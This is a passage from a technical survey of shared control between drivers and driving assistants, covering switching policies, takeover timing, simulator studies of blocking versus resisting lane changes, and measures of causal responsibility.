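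Over 1,000 random starting states, Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than the human alone (43.2) and 11% lower than the autonomous controller alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which do not match its table of results. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the error exceeded a fixed limit, had an average cost of 55.3, higher than either party alone. It switched less often than Flip-Team (0.92 times on average, compared with 1.8), so the timing of its switches must have been worse.

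The gain from switching is modest, and the reported policy does not quite match the theory. The human attempts overrides early in the flight, when *p* is 0.3, although the theorem rules out lone attempts below 0.6.

The same researchers have also simulated vehicles. In *Flip Co-op* (2025), a vehicle follows a straight road, a left-hand bend and another straight, and *Flip-Team* includes a lane-tracking task. In such tasks the cost rises smoothly with the distance from the intended path. This allows the switching rules to be computed in advance from a few matrices, and if the switching costs are equally scaled, the critical threshold is the same in every state. The cost of colliding with a car alongside does not rise smoothly, because a lane change that is harmless at one moment can be disastrous the next. A version for driving in traffic would have to calculate the costs state by state, which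 takes far more computing.

The rules for handovers would also need to change. In Flip-Team, the assistant can take over only if both it and the human request the handover, so a driver who falls asleep remains in control. A car would need a rule that treats a lack of response to repeated warnings as consent, as the systems for which Euro NCAP awards points do. If the assistant reaches its limits and the driver does nothing, the assistant stays in control and needs a fallback such as stopping. A driver also needs much longer than a tenth of a second to take over, so the model's state would have to include handovers in progress. The driver and assistant would also need separate objectives wherever their aims differ.

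### What the driver's attention is worth

A planner can also treat the human's attention as a resource and decide when to ask for it. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) combine Markov models of the system under automatic control, the system under human control, and the human's attention. The automatic controller can request more or less attention, and the human responds with some probability. The human can take control only when sufficiently attentive.

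The planner is designed with two aims, to complete the task and to limit the human's effort. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. Many policies usually meet this condition, and the user picks one by weighting the aims. Fu and Topcu minimise the larger of the two weighted shortfalls from each aim's best achievable value, because adding the weighted aims can miss some Pareto optimal policies.

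In one example, a robot arm puts a small and a large object into a box. Acting alone, the robot succeeds with probability 0.85 for the small object and 0.5 for the large one. A human operating it remotely succeeds with probability 0.95 and 0.75, respectively. Each step carries a penalty of 10 if it leaves the human attentive and 5 otherwise. If only speed matters, the robot immediately asks for the human's attention and the human moves both objects as soon as possible, whereas the robot does everything if only effort matters.

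With weights of 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for effort, the human still handles the large object when attentive. If only the small one is left, the robot lets the human's attention drop and takes over if the human's current attempt fails. This compromise reflects the success rates, since human control reduces the average number of attempts from 2 to about 1.33 on the large object but saves only about 0.12 attempts on the small one. A car could likewise ask for the driver's attention before a difficult merge but not on an empty road.

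Fu and Topcu assume that all three models are known and that the human performs equally well in every state where human control is allowed, though they acknowledge that boredom or tiredness can impair performance. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may count as attentive without yet knowing what is in the next lane.

### Levels of autonomy learned from the driver

In the models so far, either the driver or the assistant has been in control. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) also allows arrangements in between. At level 0 the human carries out the action. At level 1 the system proposes it and waits for approval, at level 2 it acts while a human supervises and can override it, and at level 3 it acts alone. Unlike the SAE levels, which classify a driving automation feature as a whole, these levels can change with every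 action, so a car might follow its lane at level 3 and overtake at level 1.

The planner picks both an action and a level. It predicts how likely the human is to approve, reject or override the action, and updates these predictions from experience. At level 2, for instance, the probability of reaching state *s′* is

P(no override) × T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) + P(override) × τ(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

where T describes what happens if the system completes action *a* and τ what happens if the human takes over.

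The system's competence for an action is the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the human will respond. Competence therefore depends on both the human and the machine. If a driver overrides every automatic lane change, the car's competence at changing lanes is low even if it would have made each change perfectly.

Basich and colleagues handle exploration more cautiously than *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*. Their system has a list of the levels it may use for each action in each state, and it needs a human's permission to try any other level. They prove that the system eventually settles on the best level everywhere if it encounters every situation often enough, the human's responses follow fixed probabilities, and the human permits the levels that lead to the best one. People's responses may change at first as they get to know the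 system, but Basich and colleagues expect them to stabilize as long as the system's abilities stay the same. A software update could change those abilities.

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) simulates a car that plans routes around Amherst, Massachusetts. The cost to the human is 10 for driving manually, 2 for considering a request, 1 for supervising and 0 at level 3, where the car drives unsupervised. A rejected request adds 3 to the system's cost, and an override adds 10. Supervised driving costs 1 + 10*q*, where *q* is the probability of an override, so it costs less than manual driving as long as *q* is below 0.9. Level 3 has the lowest cost wherever the human permits it, so the human's permission is the main safeguard.

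On a fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 responses from the simulated human to reduce its costs substantially. On random routes, it reached the best level in all reachable states, but it needed about twice as many responses when the human was only 80% consistent as when the human was more consistent. It also learned to avoid busy areas and single-lane roads, where it would have needed more help. In a second simulation, the car had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. It could not ask for approval there because decisions came so quickly that waiting for an answer might be dangerous. It needed slightly more than 100 responses to reach the best level in all reachable states.

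Early tests on a prototype car showed that people may base their responses on features the model lacks. Suppose a driver approves lane changes in dry weather and rejects them in rain. If it rains half the time and the model does not include the weather, the driver's answers seem random. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method that treats apparently random answers as a sign of a missing feature and searches the sensor data for one that explains them. In the 2022 simulations of the obstacle, cars without this method left the driving to the human in many situations that the cars could have handled. The people in these experiments were all simulated.

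### Takeovers that come too late

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, require that the party in control always be able to act in the current state. A capability function lists the parties that can act in each state. In their driving example, the list always includes the human but includes the car only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. A state is live if the party in control is on its list, and a policy is strong if it guarantees that the system stays in live states.

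Handovers can fail, for instance because the driver is distracted. Suppose the mapped road ends in *n* steps and each request to take over succeeds with probability one half. Ten requests in a row would still all fail about once in 1,000 times, so no policy based on requests alone is strong.

Wray and colleagues solve this by assuming that the car can always abort the handover safely by pulling over. If pulling over takes three of the *n* available steps, the car must start when three remain, which leaves the driver *n* − 3 steps to respond. The guarantee depends on having a place to stop, which may not exist in a tunnel or at roadworks.

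A separate model controls the handover. It tracks the time remaining, the last message to the driver and an estimate of the driver's condition from imperfect sensors. Based on these, it selects whether to send another message, perhaps a more insistent one, or to abort. It also accounts for the annoyance that too many messages cause the driver. The results feed into the route planner, which can avoid roads where a handover is likely to fail. In the full version of the paper, Wray and colleagues show that the combined model provides the required guarantees and test it on road data from ten cities.

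The human is listed as capable in every state, so the guarantee covers cases where the car enters a road it cannot handle, but not cases where the driver accepts control without being ready. To cover both, the capability function would have to depend on the driver's attention as well as the road, as in Fu and Topcu's model.

How early a car should ask the driver to take over is an empirical question. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes the time drivers take to regain control from the time budget they are given. It describes how these two times and takeover quality are related only in qualitative terms, as a basis for research on sufficient budgets, so it gives no number to use in a model. An average takeover time would not be enough to set the budget, since a budget equal to the median would leave half of all drivers late.

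### Can switching replace blocking?

The approaches differ in what they aim for, who can start a switch and what they take for granted.

| Approach | Aim | Who can start a switch | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* | Low total cost of actions, control and switches | The switching policy | Each party's choices depend only on the present state |
| Banik and Hovakimyan | Low shared cost | The human alone, with probability *p*, or both together | Both parties have the same objective |
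| Fu and Topcu | Task success with little human effort | The planner, to the human only if attentive | The models of attention and performance are known |
| Basich and colleagues | Low cost, including human help | The planner by choosing a level, or the human by overriding | The human responds consistently |
| Wray and colleagues | Low trip cost, with a capable party always in control | The planner | The car can always abort a handover safely |

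Free and immediate switching can reproduce the lane model's safe rule. The assistant takes control and keeps the lane when the car is in lane 1 and *g* is −1, 0 or 1, and otherwise leaves control to the driver. The car then moves exactly as it would with blocks. But if the driver can also brake, a switch takes away braking too, which a block leaves to the driver. If each switch costs 8, each overtaking car also adds 16 to the cost of a careful driver's trip, whereas a block would never affect that driver.

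A delay makes the difference larger. Suppose a handover takes one step. In lane 1, the assistant can never safely return control, because from every value of *g* the other car may be at −1, 0 or 1 by the time the driver has control. With a block, the driver could still change lanes at −2 and 2. On the longer road, where *g* runs from −4 to 4, the assistant can return control when the other car is at least three positions away, and must start taking it back when the other car is two positions away.

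Most of these methods also minimise expected cost, which is a weaker requirement than the safe rule. If the other car gains from (1, −1) only once in 10,000 steps, the driver who tries to change lanes with probability 0.2 has an expected collision loss of 0.2 per step. At a switching cost of 8, the policy that minimises expected cost leaves this driver in control unless the situation lasts more than 40 steps, whereas the safe rule blocks the lane change from the start.

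Switching control to the assistant can still prevent collisions that the assistant could not prevent just by blocking lane changes, such as hitting a stopped vehicle ahead. An assistant that takes control early enough can brake, steer around the vehicle if the next lane is free, or pull over.

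## What happens when real people have their choices restricted?

In the lane model, when the assistant blocks a lane change, the driver stays in lane 1 and can choose again in the next step. A real driver may also push against the wheel, brake too late or, after a few weeks, stop checking the mirrors. Measuring how often each happens requires experiments with people.

The experiments closest to the blind spot scene come from the University of Tsukuba in Japan. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes "soft protection", which the driver can override, from "hard protection", which the driver cannot. In a lane change, soft protection makes the steering wheel resist, while hard protection blocks the manoeuvre.

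*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings with automatic action and found that both prevented accidents. Participants accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) tested a warning, a stiffer steering wheel and a system that cancelled the driver's steering. Cancelling the steering prevented more collisions than stiffening the wheel, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two.

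### Pushing through a stiff wheel

*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) gives detailed collision counts for resisting and blocking. It is the summary of a thesis by Alzamili, who otherwise publishes as Husam Muslim. In the first experiment, 48 drivers in a simulator travelled at 80 km/h and repeatedly came up behind a car doing 70 km/h. Four of each driver's 24 lane changes were dangerous.

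If the driver steered towards a vehicle in the blind spot, an alarm sounded and the system intervened. For half the drivers, the torque on the steering wheel rose from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. For the other half, a computer disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels and kept the car in its lane, while the driver still controlled the pedals. Each driver faced two situations that the system could handle and two that it could not.

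| Situation | Type of collision | Stiff wheel | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's abilities | With a vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's abilities | With the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | With a vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | With the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

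In the situations that the systems could handle, the block prevented every side collision, while six occurred with the stiff wheel. If the two systems were equally effective and the collisions were independent, all six would fall in the same group only about 3% of the time.

The wheel was very stiff. Its torque of 9.6 newton metres is equivalent to a force of about 50 newtons at the rim, which is the most that UNECE allows a driver to need to override emergency steering. Even so, in one out of eight dangerous lane changes, the driver pushed through or gave way too late to avoid a collision. A car could pass Euro NCAP's lane-change test and still have such collisions, because the test assumes that the driver doesn't resist the steering.

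The experiment probably overstates how often this would happen on a road. The drivers were told to overtake without braking, and they had no way to check the blind spot in the simulator. A driver in a real car could look over their shoulder when the wheel stiffened.

The second experiment split 40 drivers into four groups of ten, one of them without assistance. Each driver faced four dangerous situations, which gave 40 events per group. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh report 27 collisions without assistance, 10 with the stiff wheel, 5 with an adaptive system and none with the block.

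These counts give a rough estimate of how much a stiff wheel discourages a lane change. If each collision represents a lane change the driver insisted on, the wheel reduced the odds of insisting from 27:13 to 10:30, a factor of about 6.2. In the logistic choice rule used earlier, that is a penalty of about 1.8. The figure includes the effect of the alarm and comes from two groups of only ten people, so a designer should not rely on it for other drivers.

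The adaptive system blocked the lane change only if the other vehicle was completely hidden in the blind spot. If the driver could see any of it through the window or in a mirror, the system stiffened the steering wheel instead. This leaves the decision to drivers when they have information of their own, but that information can mislead them. One of the visible vehicles was approaching at 100 km/h, and drivers tended to misjudge its speed.

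### Hazards beyond the assistant's abilities

Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), considers hard protection effective if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be faultless. As a counterexample, he describes a case where a tanker full of petrol suddenly brakes just ahead and even full braking may not prevent a collision.

The first Tsukuba experiment included a similar emergency. A motorcycle in the blind spot triggered the intervention, and then the car ahead stopped so abruptly that the driver almost certainly had to steer to avoid it. The block lasted until three seconds after the motorcycle was clear, and a car travelling at 80 km/h covers 67 metres in that time.

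In situations the systems could not handle, drivers hit the car ahead 20 times with the block and nine times with the stiff wheel. Only half of these situations involved the sudden stop, so up to 20 of the 24 blocked drivers may have hit the stopping car. The version of the lane model with a stopped vehicle ahead predicts this weakness.

Drivers also braked sooner with the stiff wheel than with the block. *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, by Muslim and Itoh, reports an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers similarly reacted earlier and made fewer errors when the wheel resisted than when the system cancelled their steering. Alzamili suggests that the block may distract drivers because the car no longer follows the steering wheel. In the lane model, a block has no effect on the driver's other actions, so the model leaves out any such distraction.

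Which system is safer depends on how often hazards exceed its abilities. The stiff wheel had 7 collisions of both types combined in the 48 situations within its abilities and 32 in the 48 beyond them. The block had 3 and 40, respectively. At these rates, the block leads to fewer collisions than the stiff wheel if less than a third of dangerous situations are beyond the system's abilities, compared with half in the experiment.

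The other situation the systems could not handle was a fast car approaching from behind, which neither could detect. Muslim and Itoh note that the drivers assumed the systems were completely reliable. Overreliance may therefore have caused some of the many side collisions, but the first experiment had no group without assistance, so it cannot show how many would have happened anyway.

None of these situations involved a false block, so the experiments cannot show whether drivers would wait, push or switch the system off after repeated false blocks. The earlier calculation of who should have final authority depends on this kind of error.

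### Acceptance and practice

Drivers' ratings showed that they accepted the block more than the stiff wheel when the hazard was within the system's abilities, and the stiff wheel more when it was not. This contradicts Alzamili's expectation that drivers would trust and accept assistance as long as they kept the final authority. Inagaki reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may not prevent every error. In the second experiment, drivers gave the adaptive system the highest ratings for trust and acceptance, although they had five collisions with it and none with the block.

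These ratings come from sessions of about three hours in which danger was common. In the first experiment, one lane change in six was dangerous. A driver who meets such a situation once a year has far fewer chances to experience the block's benefit and might be less willing to accept it.

Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 drivers over a month. On the first day, the drivers had no assistance and collided in 77 of 168 dangerous situations. On the second, after reading a manual, they drove with the adaptive system and had 26 collisions. The third and fourth days began with practical training, and collisions fell to 8 and then to none. Drivers' trust in the system fell after they first used it and rose again with practice.

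Models that give the driver a fixed policy cannot represent this improvement. But the drivers may have improved because they learned to expect a vehicle in the next lane, which could have happened without the system. Every driver went through the same stages in the same order and met the same four kinds of hazard each day. A group that practised for a month without assistance would have helped to separate the effect of this learning from the effect of the system.

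The month of training also does not show whether drivers become careless once they trust the system, because the participants did not drive without it again at the end. Inagaki distinguishes overtrust, the mistaken judgement that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, the decision to depend on it because of that judgement. He argues that drivers are unlikely to over-rely on automatic emergency braking because it acts for only a few seconds in rare emergencies, so they have no time to use the freed attention for anything else.

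His argument is weaker for lane changes. A driver who trusts the system to block an unsafe lane change can skip looking over their shoulder every time, which saves a little effort even if the system never intervenes. A fair test would measure mirror checks before drivers receive the system, after several months with it, and after they switch it off.

### When each party misses different obstacles

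In the Tsukuba experiments, the driver could not see the main danger. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) describes a University of Michigan experiment in which either the driver or the automation could miss an obstacle. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at a constant 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles on its centreline. In each run, the driver could not see two of the obstacles, the automation could not detect another two, and both could perceive the other six. The participants knew this, but not which obstacles were which.

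The experiment compared three schemes:

- With driver-initiated takeover, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button.
- With automatic intervention, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over.
- With haptic shared control, both acted on the wheel all the time, and the driver could prevail by gripping harder or yield by relaxing.

| Scheme | Hits, perceptible to both | Hits, hidden from the driver | Hits, hidden from the automation |
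|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated takeover | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Automatic intervention | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

Automatic intervention failed most often when the driver could not see the obstacle. Participants were often unwilling to let the motor turn the wheel, and by holding on they steered into obstacles that only the automation had detected. The scheme was meant to take complete control, but because the motor turned the same wheel that the driver was holding, it could only resist the driver's steering, not block it. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a steer-by-wire car would behave very differently. The block in the Tsukuba simulator, which worked by wire, prevented every side collision it was designed to prevent.

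Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control performed best overall. It had 6 hits out of 330, compared with 10 for driver-initiated takeover and 22 for automatic intervention. But the schemes differed significantly in hits only for obstacles hidden from the driver, where automatic intervention did worse than the other two. The case for haptic shared control over driver-initiated takeover therefore rests mainly on how people drove around the obstacles they avoided. With haptic shared control, they started to turn earlier on average and swerved less widely.

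The same distinction matters for the takeover button. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it performed worst when the automation missed an obstacle, yet participants hit only one of those 66 obstacles. They avoided the others late, leaving the centreline an average of 8.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 11.0 metres under automatic intervention. At 36 km/h, this is a difference of about a quarter of a second, which would not show up in a model that records only whether there was a crash.

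Sharing control also caused collisions. People driving alone hit none of the 264 obstacles they could see, and the automation alone hit none of the 24 it could detect. Together they hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both could perceive. At the shared-control rate, people driving alone would have hit about four of their 264. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the automation to a back-seat driver, who may cause errors instead of helping.

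In the lane model, a second party that can only keep the car in a safe lane never causes a crash. In the Michigan experiment, both parties could turn the wheel in either direction. Some of the extra collisions may therefore come from the conflict described earlier, in which one party steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

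Faults were also much more common than on a road, since one party or the other missed four obstacles out of ten. This gave participants a reason to stay alert throughout each 90-second run. People who have watched an automated system work perfectly for months may respond more slowly, but the experiment did not test this.

### Authority and the feeling of control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026), George, Suryana and colleagues examined how drivers experience their control over partly automated cars. Meaningful human control is the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does. In their experiment, 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual reality headsets and steered with a motorised wheel.

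The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated ones. In every automated run, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer to avoid a collision. In four of the automated runs, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel (haptic shared control). In the other four, the automation stopped applying torque when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, and gradually resumed after the driver had relaxed for more than a second (traded control).

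With haptic shared control, drivers responded sooner to the failure, needed less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. This supports the idea that continuous contact with the wheel prepares drivers to intervene. However, the study used different methods to detect the start of a response in the two modes, so part of the difference in reaction times may come from the measurement.

George and colleagues also predicted 15 relations between what drivers did and how they rated the experience, and confirmed one. The more the driver's torque opposed the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. This result (*p* = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests. The car followed a recorded path with fixed settings and did not understand drivers' intentions, so drivers can feel understood just because the automation happens to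 steer the way they want.

George and colleagues also predicted that drivers would give lower ratings for "sufficient control" in runs where they reacted later to the failure, but the ratings were higher. One explanation they offer is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Whatever the cause, a driver's sense of control is a poor measure of authority in the formal sense, because the rules on who could override whom stayed the same within each mode.

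The drivers' role was to correct the automation when it was wrong. The study did not test how they would feel about a car that prevented them from making a mistake, as blind spot intervention does. They also knew the system might fail, and it did in all eight automated runs. George and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for the evaluation method, partly because the participants were few and similar in background.

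### Choosing from a shorter list

The experiments with cars restrict the driver at a single moment. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) restricted people throughout a game of many steps. Their study was much larger, with 1,600 participants who each played ten games.

The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. In each step, the player extinguishes one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to some of the neighbouring tiles. The aim is to save as many tiles as possible. An AI trained on the game beforehand scores each burning tile by how useful it would be to extinguish. The player can choose only from the highest-scoring tiles, and the others appear faded. In the terms used earlier, the system removes actions rather than blocking attempts.

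The system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst 0. It then allows the best action and every action *a* for which

score(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε,

where *W* is a very small random bonus and ε sets how much freedom the player has. With ε = 0.1 and scores of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, the player can nearly always choose between the first two. With ε = 1, every action is available. With ε = 0, the AI's favourite is usually the only option.

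The random bonus ensures that a small change in ε has only a small effect on average performance. Straitouri and colleagues rely on this in an algorithm that searches for the best ε. It tests the midpoints of several intervals, discards the intervals with clearly worse results and halves the rest.

At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players with a short list scored 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so for every 100 points that unrestricted players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and players with a short list lost about 70. Most of the improvement came from the AI's ranking, but the people's choices added a little more, even though the same people did much worse than the AI when they could choose freely.

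The result shows that a person who makes mistakes can do worse with more options. Someone who always picks the best available action would do at least as well with more options as with fewer.

The method would work badly for a lane change. If the system rescales the scores separately in each state, the better of the two actions, "keep" and "change", always scores 1 and the other 0. At ε = 0.1, the driver would practically never have a choice, and the AI would drive. The safe rule in the lane model allows both actions at *g* = −2 and 2, even if one is much better for the driver, because safety is its only criterion.

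An action with nearly the best average score could still carry a small risk of a crash, so it might stay on the list. The game also pauses the fire until the player has chosen, whereas a driver may have only a second to react and can push against the wheel. Straitouri and colleagues caution that they tested only one simple game and that high-stakes uses would need additional attention to safety.

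### Interventions in cars on the road

Honda's *Lane Change Collision Mitigation*, a system for production cars, operates at medium to high speeds. If another vehicle is approaching from behind in the next lane, the car gives audible and visible warnings and assists with the steering to prompt the driver to abandon the lane change. As Honda describes it, the system leaves the decision to the driver, so it is closest to the stiff wheel in the Tsukuba experiments. The block's perfect record against side collisions is therefore little evidence of how well such a car would prevent them.

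Blind spot intervention also begins with a warning, which makes it hard to measure what the intervention itself adds. If cars with the system have fewer lane-change collisions than cars without it, the warning may account for the whole difference. The fairest comparison is with similar cars that have only the warning.

Such a comparison needs a very large number of cars. As an invented example, suppose cars without any blind spot function have one lane-change collision per 1,000 car-years, cars that only warn have 20% fewer, and cars that also intervene have 30% fewer. Each group would need about 76,000 car-years for the difference between no function and intervention to be twice its random error. Each would need about 600,000 to distinguish intervention from warning with the same confidence.

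When some drivers switch the function off, its effect looks smaller in crash records than it is while the function is on. Suppose it prevents 40% of lane-change collisions while it is on, and a quarter of drivers switch it off. If those drivers are as likely to cause these collisions as the rest, crash records will show a 30% reduction. If they would cause half of all lane-change collisions without the function, the reduction will be 20%. The second case is plausible, because drivers who often steer towards occupied lanes trigger the most interventions and so have the most reason to switch the function off.

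## Who is responsible when one party has narrowed the other's options?

Suppose an assistant blocks a lane change because its sensor wrongly detects a car alongside, and the driver then hits a vehicle stopped ahead. The block contributed to the collision, and the driver may have too, for example by braking late. Causal responsibility is the size of each party's contribution. Blame is a judgement that also depends on what those involved knew, intended and should have done. Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or requires to pay.

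*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) adds role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. At Level 2, for instance, the driver has a duty to supervise the car throughout. A person who has such a duty but lacks the authority to fulfil it is in a "responsibility-authority double bind". Psychologists treat causal responsibility as a precondition for blame, and it is a major factor in liability, so it makes sense to measure it first.

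### Counting the safe actions that remain

A driver who closes in behind another car takes away that car's option of braking. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, base a measure on this idea. On a road, nobody can simply not act, since even a stationary car gets in the way. They therefore compare each action with a reference move, the action that the norms of the situation prescribe. If everyone makes their reference move, nobody collides. The score of party *i* for its effect on party *j* is

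FeAR = (*n*_ref − *n*) / (*n*_ref + ε),

where *n* is the number of collision-free actions that *j* has, given what the others actually do, and *n*_ref is the number *j* would have had if *i* had made its reference move. The tiny positive number ε avoids division by zero, and scores beyond −1 or 1 count as −1 or 1. At a score of 1, *i* has left *j* with no safe action and bears complete causal responsibility. A negative score means that *i* has left *j* more safe actions than the reference move would have.

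George and colleagues tried this on a grid where each party can stay put or move up to four cells in one of four directions. In one example, two parties stand in a narrow lane and the reference move is to stay. If the left-hand party stays, the other has six safe moves. If it moves one cell closer, five remain, for a score of 1/6, or 0.17. If the right-hand party moves one cell closer, the other's safe moves drop from four to three, for a score of 0.25. Removing one move gives a higher score when the other party has fewer safe moves to start with.

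The score also depends heavily on the norm. If the reference move is two cells to the right, as on a road where traffic has to keep moving, it leaves the other party four safe moves. The left-hand party's single step to the right leaves five, so the step that was restrictive under the previous norm now scores −0.25, which makes it considerate.

In another example, one party at an intersection is caught between a follower and someone crossing ahead. When the follower speeds up, its score rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The score stays at 0.7 whether the middle party gets through, hits the crossing party or gets hit from behind, because it depends on the options left to the middle party, not on which one that party takes. If the crossing party stays put, the follower's score falls to 0.4. The measure covers a single moment, treats all actions as equally likely and ignores what anyone knew.

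### Scoring the assistant in the lane model

In state (1, −1) of the lane model, suppose the other car's reference move is to hold its position. If it holds its position and the assistant allows lane changes, the driver has two safe actions, "keep" and "change". If the other car draws level, only "keep" is safe. The other car's score for drawing level is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

When "allow" is the assistant's reference move, the score for a block depends on whether one counts the driver's collision-free actions or the distinct safe states those actions lead to.

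| Other car | What one counts | With "allow" | With "block" | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Safe actions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Holds | Distinct safe outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Draws level | Safe actions | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Draws level | Distinct safe outcomes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we score actions, the unnecessary block in the first row counts as no loss to the driver, because a blocked attempt to change lanes harms no one. An assistant that blocked every lane change would never get a positive score in the ten-state lane model. Scoring outcomes includes the driver's loss but gives the assistant no credit for preventing a crash.

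Removing "change" from the driver's options produces the same movements as blocking it. But even when one counts actions, removal scores 0.5 if the other car holds and 0 if it draws level, because the driver can no longer make a harmless attempt, so there is none to count.

This is only an illustration, since George and colleagues designed the measure for separate bodies that can collide, where one body restricts another by making its actions dangerous. A driving assistant instead makes the driver's action ineffective, so anyone applying the measure to an assistant must first decide whether an ineffective action still counts as an option.

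The scores also depend on the reference move. If the norm for the assistant is the safe rule, which requires a block at *g* = −1, a block always scores 0. Under this norm, an assistant that allows the lane change while the other car draws level scores 0.5 for failing to intervene, if one counts actions.

### Continuous movement and groups

Real cars are not limited to 17 moves, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as an acceleration of any strength and direction, held for a short time. A program divides the range of accelerations into small cells and counts a cell as safe only if it finds no collision for any acceleration in that cell. The formula then uses the total area of the safe cells instead of the number of safe actions.

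For example, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path reduces the pedestrian's safe area by 30% and scores 0.3. The pedestrian then slows down, which enlarges the robot's safe area by 10%, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. But when two paths cross, a party that slows down can also stay in the other's way for longer and score 0.1, while speeding up clears the way and scores −0.2.

In a rear-end collision, a follower accelerates towards a leader that is braking lightly. The follower scores 0.5 for its effect on the leader, and the leader scores 0.2 for its effect on the follower. George and colleagues suggest that these separate scores could help divide the costs of damage to each vehicle.

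The measure fails when either of two parties would have caused the harm alone. If two people close in on a third from opposite sides, and either would hit them, each of the two scores 0, because the third would still have no safe action if only one of them had stayed put. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the actions of everyone in a group with their reference moves at once, which gives the two people together a positive score.

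An assistant and another car can form such a group. Suppose a stopped vehicle is one step ahead of the driver in lane 1, the other car draws level from *g* = −1, and the assistant blocks lane changes, so the driver has no safe action. Without the block, the driver could only change lanes into the other car. If the other car had held its position, the block would still have kept the driver in lane 1. The assistant and the other car therefore each score 0 individually but about 1 together, and an investigator who looked only at individual scores would find nobody responsible.

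Holding every member of a large group responsible would also be a mistake, so George and colleagues' algorithm first looks for individuals who restrict someone on their own, then for pairs and larger groups that do so only together. It then adds parties whose influence depends on those already found. In a simulated scene where a robot crossed the paths of seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of them according to individual scores and all seven according to group scores. In random simulations with eight parties, group effects were strongest when everyone crossed an intersection aggressively, and they weakened with distance.

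### How much of the outcome depends on the human?

Douer and Meyer ask how much a person contributes on average over many decisions. They measure uncertainty by entropy, *H*, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. If *Z* is the outcome and *Y* stands for everything the automation registers and decides, the human's responsibility is

Resp = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known. It is 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation and 0 if the automation's part fully determines it.

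Suppose a driver tries to change lanes in half of all steps, and the assistant independently blocks lane changes in half. The car then changes lanes a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. When the assistant blocks the change, the outcome is certain. When it allows the change, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The driver's responsibility is 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62.

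The same calculation with the roles exchanged also gives the assistant 0.62. The two figures add up to more than 1 because a lane change needs both parties, and each calculation assigns that joint effect to the party being assessed. The assistant's figure therefore can't be found by subtracting the driver's 0.62 from 1.

The measure also depends on how predictable the human's actions are, which can differ from how much the human causes. If a driver and a warning system both always judge the next lane correctly, the driver's action is fully predictable from the warning. The driver's responsibility is then 0, even if the driver never looks at the warning and decides alone.

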